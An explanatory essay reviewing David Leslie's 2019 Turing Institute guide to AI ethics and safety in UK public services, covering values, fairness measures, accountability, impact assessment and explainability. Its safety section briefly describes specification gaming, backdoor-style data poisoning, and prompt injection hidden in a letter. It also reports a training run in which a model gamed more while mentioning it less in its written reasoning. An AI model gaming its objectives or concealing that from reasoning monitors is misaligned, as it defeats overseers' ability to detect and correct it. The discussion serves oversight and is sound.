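# David Leslie's "Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety", a guide for the UK public sector

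## What the guide is, how it is built, and its four values

*Understanding Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety* is a guide for British public bodies on how to design and use AI systems responsibly. The ethicist David Leslie wrote it, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published it in June 2019. Leslie was then Ethics Fellow in the institute's public policy programme, according to the University of Southampton's *Using AI in the public sector* (2019). The programme was a year old, publicly funded, and had two government partners: the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a joint unit of two ministries that oversaw the national AI strategy, and the Government Digital Service, which leads the move of public services online. The guide is mainly for people who run departments and deliver projects. Its publication record also lists data scientists,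 engineers and experts in the field where a system will operate.

The work began in 2018 inside the Ministry of Justice. According to the ministry's *Principles to Practice* (2025), researchers from the Turing interviewed staff across the department and consulted its management, and these conversations and desk research led to the guide's values and principles. The ministry also mentions "further consultation" but does not say with whom. It does not mention consulting prisoners or defendants, the people a justice department's systems make predictions about.

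The guide is easy to confuse with its summary, which is a chapter in separate government guidance. The Office for AI and the Government Digital Service published that guidance, also in June 2019, and printed it the next year as *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2020). Most of it covers practical questions, such as whether AI suits the task, how to prepare the data, and whether to build or buy. Trendall (2019), a journalist at *Civil Service World*, credits the Turing with the chapter on ethics and safety, which condenses Leslie's text into a few pages and refers readers to the full version for help applying it. The chapter gives each of the four values one line and doesn't explain what they require.

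Leslie defines AI ethics as a set of values, principles and techniques that apply "widely accepted standards of right and wrong" to the development and use of AI. The field arose in response to harm, and Leslie lists six kinds. A system that learns from data about an unequal society can reproduce its discrimination. People may lose their means of redress because they can find nobody to hold responsible for a decision about them. A model may work in ways too complex for anyone to follow, which hides any bias. Developers may take personal data without proper consent, or an organisation may profile and nudge people without their knowledge. Heavy automation can cut people off from one another. A carelessly built system may work badly, which hurts people and wastes public money.

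The six harms mostly concern predictive models, the kind that score or sort people. The government's guide from the same period described AI as performing narrow tasks and generally unable to "be imaginative", which general-purpose models have since made outdated. The list of harms is less dated, but it has a gap. Leslie mentions misuse as a cause of harm, but none of the six entries covers a person who uses a capable model for a hostile purpose. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a training workbook that updates Leslie's guide, fills this gap with the example of someone using a powerful "frontier" model to produce cyberattacks, bioweapons or mass disinformation.

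### Three levels, and how much effort each project needs

Leslie responds to these harms at three levels, from the most general to the most concrete. The SUM Values, so called because they "support, underwrite and motivate" responsible work, help a team judge whether a project is ethically permissible. The FAST Track Principles (fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency) guide how the team builds and runs the system so that it does not discriminate and deserves the public's trust. The process-based governance framework sets out who does what, when, and with what record, so that the team can justify both the system and the way it came about.

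Putting permissibility first makes sense, because a team can produce an accurate, fair and well-documented model that nobody should have built. Cosmina Dorobantu, then deputy director of the Turing's public policy programme, made this point to Trendall about local councils that were short of social workers after budget cuts and were looking to machine learning to find children at risk. She said that people can write such an algorithm, though they argue about its accuracy, but that the more important question was "whether you should write that algorithm in the first place". In local authorities, that question usually fell to the person who administered the IT system, who was in no position to answer it.

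Leslie asks for less oversight where a system is not safety-critical, does not directly affect people's lives and does not process sensitive social data. A spam filter, for example, raises fewer ethical problems than a model that detects cancer in blood samples. Every project still needs some oversight, because even a trivial one uses money and staff that could have gone elsewhere. The government's summary replaces the cancer example with a model that identifies vulnerable children, which was closer to what councils had in mind.

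This rule is circular because the team has to judge the stakes before it knows how closely to examine the project, and a team that believes its project is harmless will not examine it very closely. General-purpose models add a complication. A department can use the same language model to sort its post and to summarise child protection files. The stakes depend on the use, so a single rating for the model would be wrong for one of them.

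### Respect, Connect, Care and Protect

Leslie drew the four values from two traditions. Bioethics, the ethics of medicine and the life sciences, contributes four principles: respect people's autonomy, protect them from harm, look after their wellbeing, and treat them justly. Human rights thinking contributes the idea that all people have equal dignity, along with entitlements such as equal freedom under the law and the right to take part in community life. According to the 2023 workbook, the reason for choosing these two traditions is that both began as responses to atrocities. Human rights followed the genocides of the mid-twentieth century, and bioethics followed scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, in which researchers experimented on people without their knowledge or consent.

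*Respect* concerns the dignity of individuals. A team has to make sure people can still make free and informed decisions about their own lives, speak and be heard, contribute to their community, and develop themselves according to their own plans. Leslie did not list privacy under this value in 2019, although he treats invasion of privacy as a harm elsewhere in the guide. He and his colleagues added privacy to *Respect* in 2023.

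*Connect* applies to both the system's effects and the team's conduct. The system should not erode conversation, human contact or social cohesion, and should strengthen them where possible. Leslie also wants the team to involve diverse people at every stage and weigh every opinion seriously. This value has no counterpart in the bioethics list and is closest to the human right to take part in community life.

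*Care* covers the wellbeing of "each and all". It means promoting the welfare of everyone the system affects, doing no harm, limiting misuse, and putting people's safety and mental and physical integrity first. *Protect* is the widest of the four values and covers social values, justice and the public interest. Under it, the team should treat people equally, support fair treatment under the law, advance the interests of as many people as possible, and consider people abroad, future generations and the biosphere.

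One AI system can raise concerns under all four values, as in the 2023 workbook's example of psychiatrists who use AI to analyse a patient's speech and suggest follow-up questions. The patient may be uncomfortable with the analysis (Respect), the tool may get in the way of the conversation with the doctor (Connect), poor training data may lead to errors that harm the patient (Care), and data from an unrepresentative group may make those errors fall on particular kinds of patient (Protect). Here all four values favour caution, but they can also conflict, and so can the aims within a single value. Care includes both promoting welfare and doing no harm, and many policies do a lot of good to many people and some harm to a few.

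### An invented case

Suppose a council wants to find households that are heading for homelessness before they reach a crisis. It links its records on council tax arrears, housing benefit, social care and health, and trains a model on data about residents who lost their homes. A housing officer then phones the households with the highest risk scores and offers help. The council does not ask anyone for permission to search the records.

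The value of care strongly favours using predictive analytics to find and contact households at risk of homelessness, because losing a home does great damage and a debt is easier to deal with before the eviction notice than after. There is also some evidence that this works. The Centre for Homelessness Impact, which evaluates homelessness programmes, reports that when Maidstone Borough Council did this, the households it contacted were less likely to become homeless. This was not a randomised trial, so those households may have differed from the rest in other ways.

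The value of Respect counts against the search. Residents gave the council this information to pay a tax or claim a benefit, and the council now uses it for another purpose. They have not heard of the search, so they cannot make an informed decision about it. Some will be glad of the phone call, but others will wonder how a stranger at the council knows about their debts and depression.

The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) has commissioned a randomised trial of this kind. The trial's privacy notice, MHCLG's *Homelessness and rough sleeping* (2024), names five English councils. A company combines data on all households in each area to identify those at higher risk, and a research firm randomly assigns these households to receive the help or not. The data include ethnicity, sexuality, mental health, substance misuse and, where available, domestic violence. The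 legal basis is the ministry's work as a public body and "substantial public interest", not consent, though residents may object or ask to withdraw. A public body can therefore have a lawful basis for such a search and still face the question that the SUM Values are meant to address.

The values would help the invented council quite a lot at first. With Respect in mind, the team might write to residents beforehand, let them opt out, and leave the health records alone. Connect is a reason to keep a person on the phone and to involve people who have been homeless in the design work. Under Protect, the team would check whether the records contain more about families who already depend on public services than about those who have never asked for help, because a model trained on such records could miss the second group.

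Each of those changes improves the tool, but a conflict remains. If the council asks for consent first, it could miss the families in the deepest trouble, because they may no longer open their post. If it does not ask, it searches the records of thousands of people who were never at risk. A team that knows the four values can describe both sides accurately, but it has no instruction for deciding how much homelessness the council would have to prevent to justify searching those records.

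### Are these "well-defined criteria"?

This complaint matters because one of the values' two stated purposes is to establish "well-defined criteria" for judging whether a project is ethically permissible. Such criteria should at least let a team recognise a project that fails them, and the SUM Values do not. When setting out the values, Leslie addresses conflicts between them in a single sentence, advising readers to encourage discussion of how to weigh the values and consider trade-offs. The government's summary repeats the claim about criteria but omits even this advice.

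A team is supposed to determine permissibility in a written review called the Stakeholder Impact Assessment. The assessment turns the values into questions, such as how the system might enhance or diminish people's autonomy, but no answer obliges the team to stop. A little further on, Leslie describes the values more modestly, as "general normative guideposts". Under fairness, Leslie does set a firm rule, telling teams to avoid models that process social data if nobody can check their inferences for discrimination, but there is no such rule for permissibility.

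A natural reply is that the objection is misplaced, because the values are meant to start a deliberation rather than determine its result. The 2019 text partly supports this reading, since its sentence on trade-offs calls the values a "starting point of conversation". The later texts support it much more clearly. In *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two*, Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) call the values a "launching point" and deny that they form a complete inventory of moral concerns. Part One says that no fixed list of values could win universal acceptance. Part One and the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Values*, a short online statement, also keep the word "criteria" but drop "well-defined", which looks like an unannounced correction.

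The reply is fairly convincing. A formula for weighing evictions against privacy would need made-up numbers, which officials could then use to avoid responsibility for their decisions. Discussion can also produce options that nobody had considered, such as the opt-out and the advance letter in the council's case.

Part Two goes further than the original guide and describes how a team might weigh conflicting values. The team can judge a project by its consequences, or it can hold to principles that good results do not override. The worked example is an automated system that speeds up housing by releasing building sites faster, but does away with the consultations in which residents and council staff get to know and trust each other. The new homes might outweigh that loss if the team judges by consequences, but the trade is unacceptable if it holds to the principle that social cohesion must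 stay intact. Leslie and colleagues call choosing between the approaches a "tricky matter" that may depend on context. That is honest, but it means the invented council has to settle which approach to use as well as its dispute about values.

The workbook places more emphasis on the quality of the discussion. Participants should be impartial, sincere, consistent, equal in standing and free from coercion. They should not exclude anyone whose interests are at stake and who could add to the group's understanding. Leslie and colleagues admit that real discussions rarely meet these standards, because powerful people steer them, and recommend training and resources for those at a disadvantage.

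In the practice exercise, trainees play planners and residents who debate a model that classifies building sites as suitable or unsuitable. They draw up plans for balancing the values, then vote on whether to develop the model. In the script, the council goes ahead whatever the vote, but it amends the project so that neighbours regain their say over individual sites, staff review each application, and the model starts in a small area. The ending has limited significance because a training exercise has to continue, but it fairly illustrates that this kind of deliberation is good at improving projects that somebody has already decided to pursue.

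On this reply, the values remain useful as a way of thinking, but they no longer count as well-defined criteria. Much also depends on who takes part. The 2019 guide has trade-offs discussed "within your team", among people who may well want to build the system, and at the first assessment the public is involved only if the team concludes that the effects will be significant. The 2023 workbook is much better on this point because it includes citizens' panels and juries. But the homelessness tool affects every household in the borough, and a panel can seat perhaps a few dozen people. Someone has to decide for everyone else whether searching their records is acceptable, and the four values neither give anyone outside the team the power to refuse nor set a level of intrusion at which the team must refuse.

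## Fairness, accountability, sustainability and safety

Once a team has decided that its project is permissible, it turns to the FAST Track Principles for how to build and run the system. Leslie says that the four principles are not equal. Fairness and sustainability are qualities that a system can have or lack, and they set the standard. Accountability and transparency are the means of holding designers and users to that standard. For example, flawless records would not make a department's unfair system any fairer, but they would help somebody prove what was wrong with it.

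Leslie adds that fairness, accountability and transparency (but not sustainability) are also principles of data protection law, so a team that processes personal data has a legal duty to comply with them.

### A minimum standard of fairness

People disagree about what fairness is, and Leslie sets a minimum standard rather than trying to settle the matter. He calls it discriminatory non-harm, under which the people who design and use an AI system must not harm others through its biased or discriminatory results. The standard covers any system that processes social or demographic data. In its full wording, Leslie asks teams to "prioritise the mitigation of bias", which they can do even if some bias remains. But he also asks them to ensure that their models have no discriminatory or inequitable impact, which is far more demanding.

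The standard has four parts: data, design, outcome and implementation fairness. Suppose a benefits department wants a model that picks out claims for its fraud investigators to check. Data fairness requires training data that are representative of the claimants, relevant to the task, and sufficiently plentiful, accurate and recent. Leslie warns that when past human judgements are used as the correct answers in training, the model learns their prejudices too. The department's records contain only the fraud that investigators found, so if they looked harder in one neighbourhood, the model will associate living there with fraud.

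To keep track of such problems, the team starts a Dataset Factsheet in the alpha phase and maintains it throughout the project. It records where the data came from and how the team processed, stored and secured them. The team also notes any unexpected problems and its judgements about whether the data are representative, sufficient and up to date.

Design fairness concerns the choices people make while building the model, such as what it should predict and which facts about a person it should use. The team has to look for hidden proxies, harmless-looking facts that stand in for something like ethnicity. It must also apply the same procedure to everyone. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a training workbook that updates this part of the guide, describes how a reasonable-looking choice can go wrong. Hospital administrators wanted to offer extra care to the patients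 who needed it most, and used each patient's past healthcare costs as the measure of need. Patients from racial minorities had lower costs because they had more trouble getting care, so the model gave them lower scores than equally ill patients from the majority.

### Six measures of a fair outcome

Outcome fairness concerns how a system's results affect different people. Leslie lists six formal measures of it, four that compare groups and two that apply to individuals. To see how they interact, suppose the fraud screen examines two groups of 100 claimants. The first group contains 50 real cases of fraud and the second contains 20. In both groups, the screen catches 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 20% of the other claimants.

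| Measure | An outcome is fair if... | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | the same share of each group receives the result | 50% flagged | 32% flagged |
| True positive rate parity | the system catches the same share of real cases in each group | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate parity | the system wrongly flags the same share of the other people in each group | 20% | 20% |
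| Positive predictive value parity | a flag is equally likely to be right in each group | 80% | 50% |
| Individual fairness | people who are alike in the relevant respects get similar results | group totals cannot show this | group totals cannot show this |
| Counterfactual fairness | a person would have had the same result as a member of a different group | group totals cannot show this | group totals cannot show this |

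In the first group, the screen catches 40 of the 50 real cases and wrongly flags 10 of the 50 honest claimants, so 40 of its 50 flags are correct. In the second group, it catches 16 of the 20 real cases and wrongly flags 16 of the 80 honest claimants, so only 16 of its 32 flags are correct. The screen passes two of the group measures and fails the other two.

This isn't a quirk of the numbers. In any group, the following holds:

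right flags ÷ wrong flags = (share of real cases caught ÷ share of others wrongly flagged) × (real cases ÷ others)

The first factor is 80% ÷ 20%, or 4, in both groups. The second is 50 ÷ 50, or 1, in one group and 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25, in the other. Multiplying the two factors gives four right flags for every wrong one in the first group, and one right flag for every wrong one in the second. If fraud is more common in one group, a screen with equal error rates will have unequal precision unless it makes no wrong flags.

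The department can improve one measure only by making another worse. To make flags in the second group 80% reliable while still catching 16 people, it would have to cut the wrong flags there from 16 to 4. It would then wrongly flag 20% of honest claimants in the first group but only 5% in the second. If it flagged 50 people in each group instead, at least 30 of the flags in the second group would be wrong, because that group has only 20 real cases. Using a different threshold for each group would also conflict with Leslie's rule that everyone should face the same procedure. If the groups were ethnic groups, it might be direct discrimination.

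Leslie acknowledges "unavoidable trade-offs" between the measures of fairness. He leaves the choice to the project team, which should consider the particular use and what is technically feasible. The team then publishes a Fairness Position Statement explaining in plain language which measure it used, so that the people affected can review it.

There is a good case for letting each team choose its fairness measure, because no measure suits every purpose. A missed tumour is usually the worst error in cancer screening, but in a fraud screen many people would worry more about accusing the innocent. A single national rule would be wrong for one of them. The team also knows the service, and a published statement at least lets outsiders see that the team made a choice.

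However, the choice determines who bears the system's mistakes, and a project team has no mandate to decide that. Considering technical feasibility could also tempt the team to adopt whichever measure its model already passes. The fraud team could truthfully report equal error rates without mentioning that half of its flags in the second group are wrong. By the time it publishes the statement, it has already built the measure into the system, and its reviewers have no power to change it. For something as serious as a fraud accusation, these objections seem stronger. Somebody who answers to the public should choose the measure, and the team should publish the results for all four group measures, which it can calculate from the same counts.

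Even then, a department would need to treat the figures with caution. The invented example stipulates how many real cases there are, but a real department knows only about the fraud it has found. Leslie also points out that many of the measures apply only to systems that distribute something, and that comparing groups requires data on protected characteristics, which may be missing or unreliable. A language model that drafts letters produces no flags to count, but it can still discriminate. The workbook gives the example of a public service chatbot that gives racist and sexist replies when a customer's name suggests that they belong to a protected group.

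### Trusting a system too much or too little

Implementation fairness concerns the officials who use a system's output, and Leslie describes two opposite errors they can make. Officials with decision-automation bias trust the system too much. They may stop checking and miss its mistakes, or follow its output when other evidence contradicts it. Officials with automation-distrust bias may ignore useful output because they are sceptical about AI or have too much faith in human expertise.

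The workbook illustrates both errors with medical cases. In one, pathologists accept a system's confident finding that there is no tumour, despite evidence of one. The model had learned to treat fat tissue as a sign that a sample was healthy. In the other, doctors reject predictions of very early breast cancer because they cannot see the cancer themselves. A doctor who overrides the system would be right in the first case and perhaps wrong in the second, so general advice to exercise critical judgement doesn't help much. The doctor needs to know how often the system is right about similar patients. Likewise, a fraud investigator who knows only the screen's overall record will trust its flags on the second group too much.

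Leslie recommends that training cover basic statistics, the system's limits and the ways people misread evidence. He says the official's screen should show the reasons for the system's output and its level of confidence. He also tells trainers not to portray AI systems as human-like, which is harder with a chatbot that writes in the first person.

Leslie and colleagues widened the standard in 2023. They tie it to three legal wrongs (direct discrimination, indirect discrimination and harassment) and extend it to biomedical data. They also expand its four parts to six by adding the fairness of a project's aims and of the institutions around it. They note the conflict between equal error rates and equal precision, require the chosen measure to be lawful, and want the public statement to include the team's reasons. A department that buys a system must also make sure the vendor can show how it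 dealt with bias. This matters for language models because a department can't write a full factsheet for training data it hasn't seen.

Unlike the SUM Values, the workbook also includes a point at which a project has to stop. In a section on the Public Sector Equality Duty, the Equality and Human Rights Commission explains that public bodies must consider a system's likely effect on people with protected characteristics before they go ahead, and monitor the actual effect afterwards. If the evidence suggests that using the system would probably lead to unlawful discrimination, they should not use it.

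### Who answers for a decision

A statistical model cannot justify a decision to a claimant or take responsibility for it as an official can. Leslie calls this the accountability gap. Involving many people makes it worse, because managers, data suppliers, engineers, policy experts and frontline staff can each say that someone else is responsible.

Leslie's remedy has two components, answerability and auditability. Answerability requires an unbroken chain of responsible people, from the first design decision to the final result, who can explain and justify decisions in plain language. Auditability lets others hold them to account. The team keeps records of the data and of every stage of the work, and lets reviewers examine the running system and reproduce its results. A department with only one of these may have a named official who cannot check what happened, or thorough records that nobody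 has to answer for.

Leslie also distinguishes anticipatory accountability, which covers what the team does before the system affects anyone, from remedial accountability, which covers explanations and corrections afterwards. He gives priority to the first and calls the second a "necessary fallback". That is broadly sensible, since it is better not to accuse an honest claimant than to explain the accusation later. But one of his reasons is that openness in advance helps people make informed decisions about "their involvement with these systems", and somebody who needs benefits to pay the rent has little choice about being involved.

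Leslie counts the loss of recourse among the harms of AI, but his guide lacks the remedy that matters most to decision subjects, a route of appeal. They are entitled to an explanation and a conversation with the implementer, who should be ready to justify the decision, and an advocate such as a lawyer or care worker may support them. Leslie also recommends explanations that show which facts would have to change to produce a different result, and calls this "actionable recourse". None of this requires an independent person to reconsider the decision, sets a deadline, or gives anyone the power to overturn it.

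The screen might flag an honest claimant because she moved house three times in a year. This kind of explanation might show her that she wouldn't have been flagged if she had moved only once, but she needs somebody who can rule that the flag was a mistake. Other law may let her challenge a decision about the benefit itself, but Leslie doesn't tell teams to connect their system to any procedure for doing so. The 2023 workbook cites Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation, which gave people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. That right probably wouldn't help her, because a human investigator takes over after the flag.

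### The Stakeholder Impact Assessment

Leslie uses "sustainability" to cover both a system's long-term effects on society and its technical safety. For the social effects, he prescribes the Stakeholder Impact Assessment (SIA), the written review in which the team also judges whether the project is permissible. The SIA has four parts, and the team works on it at three points in the project. He wants one even for back-office systems.

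The team first works on the document in the alpha phase, when it formulates the problem, and completes two parts. One contains general questions about the SUM Values, who is most vulnerable and what the system is trying to predict. For the other, the team writes its own questions about the particular service. In the fraud project, the most useful general question would be whether the target is "fair, reasonable, and widely acceptable". If the department counts every overpayment as fraud, it will train the model partly on honest mistakes, including the department's own.

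The team returns to the assessment after training and testing the model but before launch. In the third part, the team checks whether the model's objective, design and test results still match what it concluded at the start, and notes any new concerns. The team must publish the assessment before the system goes live, and set dates for a public consultation and a reassessment.

The team repeats the third assessment for as long as the system is in use, with a public consultation before each reassessment. In the fourth part, the team compares the effects it expected with the real ones, using performance data and reports from officials and the public. It also considers how to mitigate and redress any harm, and whether the population has changed so much that the model needs retraining.

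The weakness is the timing of public consultation. Before a system is built, the public has a say only if the team thinks the effects will be significant, so people can count on being consulted only once it is running, when changes are more expensive. Publication before launch helps a little, but Leslie sets no minimum period between the two, so a department could launch the day after publishing.

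The schedule also assumes the team trains its own model. A department that rents a language model has no training stage, and its supplier may replace the model at any time. The pre-launch check would still be useful if the department repeated it for each new version.

In their sustainability workbook, Leslie and colleagues add more preparation to the assessment. The team first analyses who has a stake in the project and reflects on how its members' positions in society differ from those of the stakeholders. It then decides how much to involve the stakeholders, in proportion to the project, and which methods to use.

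### Safety: four goals and five risks

Leslie treats technical safety as the other half of sustainability and sets four goals for it. Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct, which can mislead on its own. The fraud screen correctly classifies 80 of the 100 people in each group, but in the second group a screen that flagged nobody would be just as accurate. Leslie therefore suggests giving more weight to more serious errors or, where the event is rare, measuring what share of flags are correct and what share of real cases the system finds. Reliability means that the system consistently does what its designers intended. A secure system resists tampering, stays available to authorised users and keeps private information private, even under attack. A robust system keeps working reliably and accurately in difficult conditions, including when its users make mistakes.

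He then describes five main risks:

- **Concept drift:** the world changes after training, as when new benefit rules make old fraud patterns irrelevant.
- **Brittleness:** the model makes serious errors in unfamiliar situations.
- **Adversarial attack:** somebody alters an input, often imperceptibly, so that a vision system reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign, for instance.
- **Data poisoning:** an attacker corrupts the training data, sometimes so that the model behaves normally until a chosen input triggers a failure.
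- **Misdirected reinforcement learning:** a system that learns by trial and error to maximise a reward finds a way of doing so that harms people.

For the first four, Leslie recommends measures such as planning for drift, rigorous testing, training on examples of attacks, and careful control of data sources. Most of this advice still applies, although the attacks have changed. For example, an attacker can try to mislead a language model by hiding an instruction in a letter it processes. Leslie's account of brittleness is more dated, because current general-purpose models handle unfamiliar tasks far better than 2019 systems did.

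Leslie attributes the fifth risk to a lack of "context-awareness, common sense, empathy, and understanding", which leaves a system unable to recognise harmful situations that its programmers did not foresee. A lack of understanding is not the whole cause, because developers still have to test for the problem in far more capable models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has a section on assessing "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Specification gaming means scoring well on the designers' measure without doing what they wanted, and it can take some understanding of how the measure works. The underlying problem is the gap between what designers reward and what they want, and a more capable model may be better at finding that gap. Leslie partly recognises this when he says that designers cannot anticipate every pitfall.

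His remedies are extensive simulation, continuous monitoring, more interpretable systems, and a mechanism that lets people override the system or shut it down. These remedies hold up better than his diagnosis, but monitoring has a complication he could not have known about. Today's models often write out their reasoning, and people can read it for signs of cheating. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an analysis from the same report, in which Google examined a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the written reasoning itself. Over the run, signs of gaming in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about it in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of gamed solutions in which the model gave no hint of what it was doing rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning its gaming about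 as often as before.

The percentages come from one small run and may not hold for other models. Still, a public body that plans to monitor a model by reading its reasoning should ask the supplier whether training put any pressure on that reasoning, and should also check the model's actions.

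## Transparency, record-keeping and explaining decisions

Transparency is the last of the FAST Track Principles, and Leslie uses the word in two senses. In the first, a system is transparent if people can understand how and why it produced a particular result. In the second, it is transparent if the people responsible can justify the result and the way they built and used the system. They have to show that both were ethically permissible, fair and safe enough to deserve public trust.

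This gives a project team three tasks. In the earlier example, the benefits department's fraud screen flags an honest claimant because she moved house three times in a year. The department has to justify the process by showing that its staff attended to ethics, fairness and safety throughout the work. It has to explain the outcome in everyday language, perhaps by telling her that her changes of address raised her score. It also has to justify the outcome by showing that flagging her on those grounds was acceptable.

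Leslie's distinction between explanation and justification is one of the most useful parts of the guide. The claimant may understand that moving house raised her score and still ask why moving house should make anyone a suspect. Leslie is less convincing when he suggests that a good process will support the justification of each outcome. It helps, but a team can follow every recommended step and still build a screening tool that is wrong about half the people it flags in one group.

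### What goes on the record

The process-based governance (PBG) framework is a plan for producing evidence of what the team did, so that the team can justify the process. It sets out which project stages need a governance action, who takes part in each action, when the team must follow it up, and how the team records it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Governance*, a later teaching text, matches the actions to principles. Under fairness, for example, the team assesses its own biases and writes the public statement about its chosen fairness measure. The team drafts the framework while planning the project and updates it as the project changes.

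Low-stakes projects need fewer of these actions, but the institute still wants basic accountability and record-keeping on every project, because the first assessment may miss a harm. This requirement partly makes up for the circular rule that lets a team decide how closely to examine its own project, because investigators will have records to consult if the team judges wrongly.

The records go into a process log, a single digital record that combines the governance actions with data from building, testing and running the model. Leslie wants the team to adapt how it presents this material to each reader. An auditor might see the training records and test results, while the claimant gets a short plain-language account with a link to the public part of the log. She and her advocate should also be able to ask for more technical detail.

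The team may withhold confidential information and anything that would help people cheat the service. In a fraud department, the second exception could cover nearly everything, since explaining why the screen flagged somebody also hints at how to avoid being flagged. Leslie says the restrictions should be reasonable but doesn't say who decides whether they are.

The Alan Turing Institute's *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023), a version of the framework for the Department for Business and Trade, includes a log template with a few sample entries. One entry records a governance action called the "Stakeholder Engagement Process", the planning of who to consult and how. M Katell logged it on 30 June 2023, it resulted in an updated project summary report, and the team last revisited it on 31 October. A reviewer could use this entry to find the right document and the person to ask about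 it.

The entry is only an illustration, but it shows the limits of such a log, since it records that somebody updated a report without showing whether the consultation changed anything. The institute says a log should include the main questions and answers from the team's ethical discussions, yet the template has no column for decisions or objections, so a reviewer would have to look for them in the documents. The next sample entry, for the Stakeholder Impact Assessment, has a date but no name. That hardly matters in a template, but in a real log it would break the chain of responsible people that Leslie's principle of accountability requires.

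### Simple models first

Explaining an outcome is much easier with some models than with others. Leslie starts with the simplest case, a linear regression with one input:

y = a + bx + ε

Suppose a department uses the equation y = a + bx + ε to predict how many weeks a claim will take (y) from the number of missing documents (x). If a is 3 and b is 2, a complete claim should take three weeks, and each missing document adds two more. A claim with four missing documents should take 11 weeks. The last term, ε, is the part of the actual time that the number of missing documents doesn't account for.

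Leslie gives three reasons why this model is easy to interpret. It is linear, so each extra document adds the same amount. It is monotonic, so the prediction always moves in the same direction as documents go missing. It is also small enough to understand as a whole. Monotonicity also matters for fairness. If a recruitment model is monotonic in exam scores, it cannot reject a candidate and select an otherwise identical one who did worse in the exam.

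A complex model can lose all three properties. One more missing document might raise the prediction for one claimant and lower it for another, depending on a hundred other facts. Even a linear model is hard to follow with ten thousand inputs, so Leslie treats interpretability as a matter of degree that depends on who is trying to understand the model.

Leslie advises teams to use interpretable methods where they can, especially when the stakes are high. These include decision trees, lists of if-then rules, and extensions of linear regression. When a team has well-organised data and knows the service well, these methods may perform well enough that it gains little from anything more complex. This is still good advice for a department that wants to score people from a table of records, but it doesn't help one that wants a system to read letters and draft replies, because no simple model does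 that well.

Leslie calls a model a black box if people cannot understand its inner workings and rationale. He accepts such models for tasks like recognising images or speech, on two conditions. The team must have thoroughly considered the risks beforehand and concluded that the use is responsible. It must also have extra tools that explain the model well enough, for that field, to mitigate the risks. The team then writes a plan covering how it will explain results, to whom, and who will do the work. These conditions leave a lot to the team's judgement, since the explanations need only be "reasonably sufficient" and the team decides whether they are.

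### Explaining a black box

Leslie's four strategies for explaining a model include internal explanation, which examines how the model's parts work together and mostly helps engineers improve it. A post-hoc explanation studies the model from outside, either by varying its inputs and seeing how its outputs change or by building a simpler model that imitates it. A team can also build an explanatory component into the system, such as a second network that generates a sentence about why the first one classified an image as it did.

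The remaining strategy is counterfactual explanation, which could show the claimant that she would have avoided the flag if she had moved only once. But there may be dozens of such possible changes, and the choice of which to mention can be arbitrary. This strategy also doesn't show how the model works internally, so it is less useful for finding a harmful combination of factors within it.

The two best-known post-hoc tools explain one result at a time. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) would make many altered copies of the flagged claimant's record, for example with fewer house moves or a different rent, and run each copy through the screen. It would then fit a simple linear regression to the scores, giving most weight to the copies closest to her real record. The regression shows which facts mattered most for cases like hers.

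It is hard to decide what counts as close. Leslie warns that a small change in this setting can produce a very different explanation, so two honest analysts could give the claimant different reasons for the same flag. LIME also relies on a simple linear model fitting the black box reasonably well near any given case, and sometimes no such model fits.

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a joint result. Suppose the screen considers only two facts, the claimant's house moves and her rent arrears. To leave a fact out, SHAP replaces it with a value from somebody else's record. Invented scores might look like this:

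| Facts taken from her own record | Fraud score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| House moves only | 30% |
| Rent arrears only | 20% |
| Both | 60% |

Including her house moves adds 20 points without the arrears and 40 points with them, so SHAP assigns the moves the average, 30 points. Including the arrears adds 10 points without the moves and 30 with them, an average of 20. The two contributions add up to the full rise from 10% to 60%. With more than two facts, SHAP takes a weighted average over every combination.

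Leslie overestimates how much calculation this takes for a model with 15 features. He says SHAP would calculate one feature's contribution 32,768 times, making 491,520 calculations for all 15. There are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations of 15 features, but each feature is present in half of them and absent from the other half, so each has 16,384 pairs to compare. SHAP therefore makes 15 × 16,384, or 245,760, comparisons, which is half of Leslie's total. The model has to score each of the 32,768 combinations only once, because the same scores can be used for all 15 features, just as the four scores in the table were enough for both facts.

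In practice, SHAP can require more computation, because it may try many stand-in values for each combination. Leslie's general point is also right, since each extra feature doubles the work. With 30 features there are over a billion combinations, so SHAP has to approximate.

A more serious weakness is that SHAP picks the stand-in values as if the features were unrelated. It might combine the claimant's three moves in a year with another person's 20 years at the same address, and use the screen to score somebody who could not exist. Even though the arithmetic would be exact, part of the explanation would describe how the screen treats such impossible combinations.

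Leslie tells teams to think "local-first", making sure they can explain individual results before they try to explain the whole model. This suits the claimant, who wants to know about her own case, but it is less suitable for finding discrimination, which is often visible only as a pattern across many cases. The screen could treat one group worse even if each of a thousand flags had a plausible explanation. An auditor therefore also needs a global explanation that is simple enough to understand but complex enough to represent the model accurately.

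### The translation rule

Technical tools can show which facts raised a score, but not what those facts mean in a person's life. Leslie addresses this with his translation rule. People who build a model translate human choices and values into it when they decide what it should predict and which facts it should use. The official who uses the result has to translate them back out, and the amount of explanation this takes is "directly proportional" to how much the builders put in. Nobody can measure either amount, so the rule is best taken as a rough guide.

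One of the two cases Leslie uses to illustrate this is cancer imaging, where a model looks for lesions in scans. Its inputs are mostly voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels, so there is little social meaning for the doctor to explain. The ethical issues are still substantial, because the doctor has to justify relying on the system when the patient's safety is at stake, and there are questions about fair access to care.

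The other case is a model that scores the risk to children in social care. The council can't measure children's safety directly, so the model might predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home within a certain time. The inputs might include earlier referrals, welfare and mental health records, and any family history of violent crime. If a family gets a high score, the social worker has to find out what these records mean in that family's circumstances. A mother's treatment for depression could be a sign that her child is in danger, or that she asked for help early.

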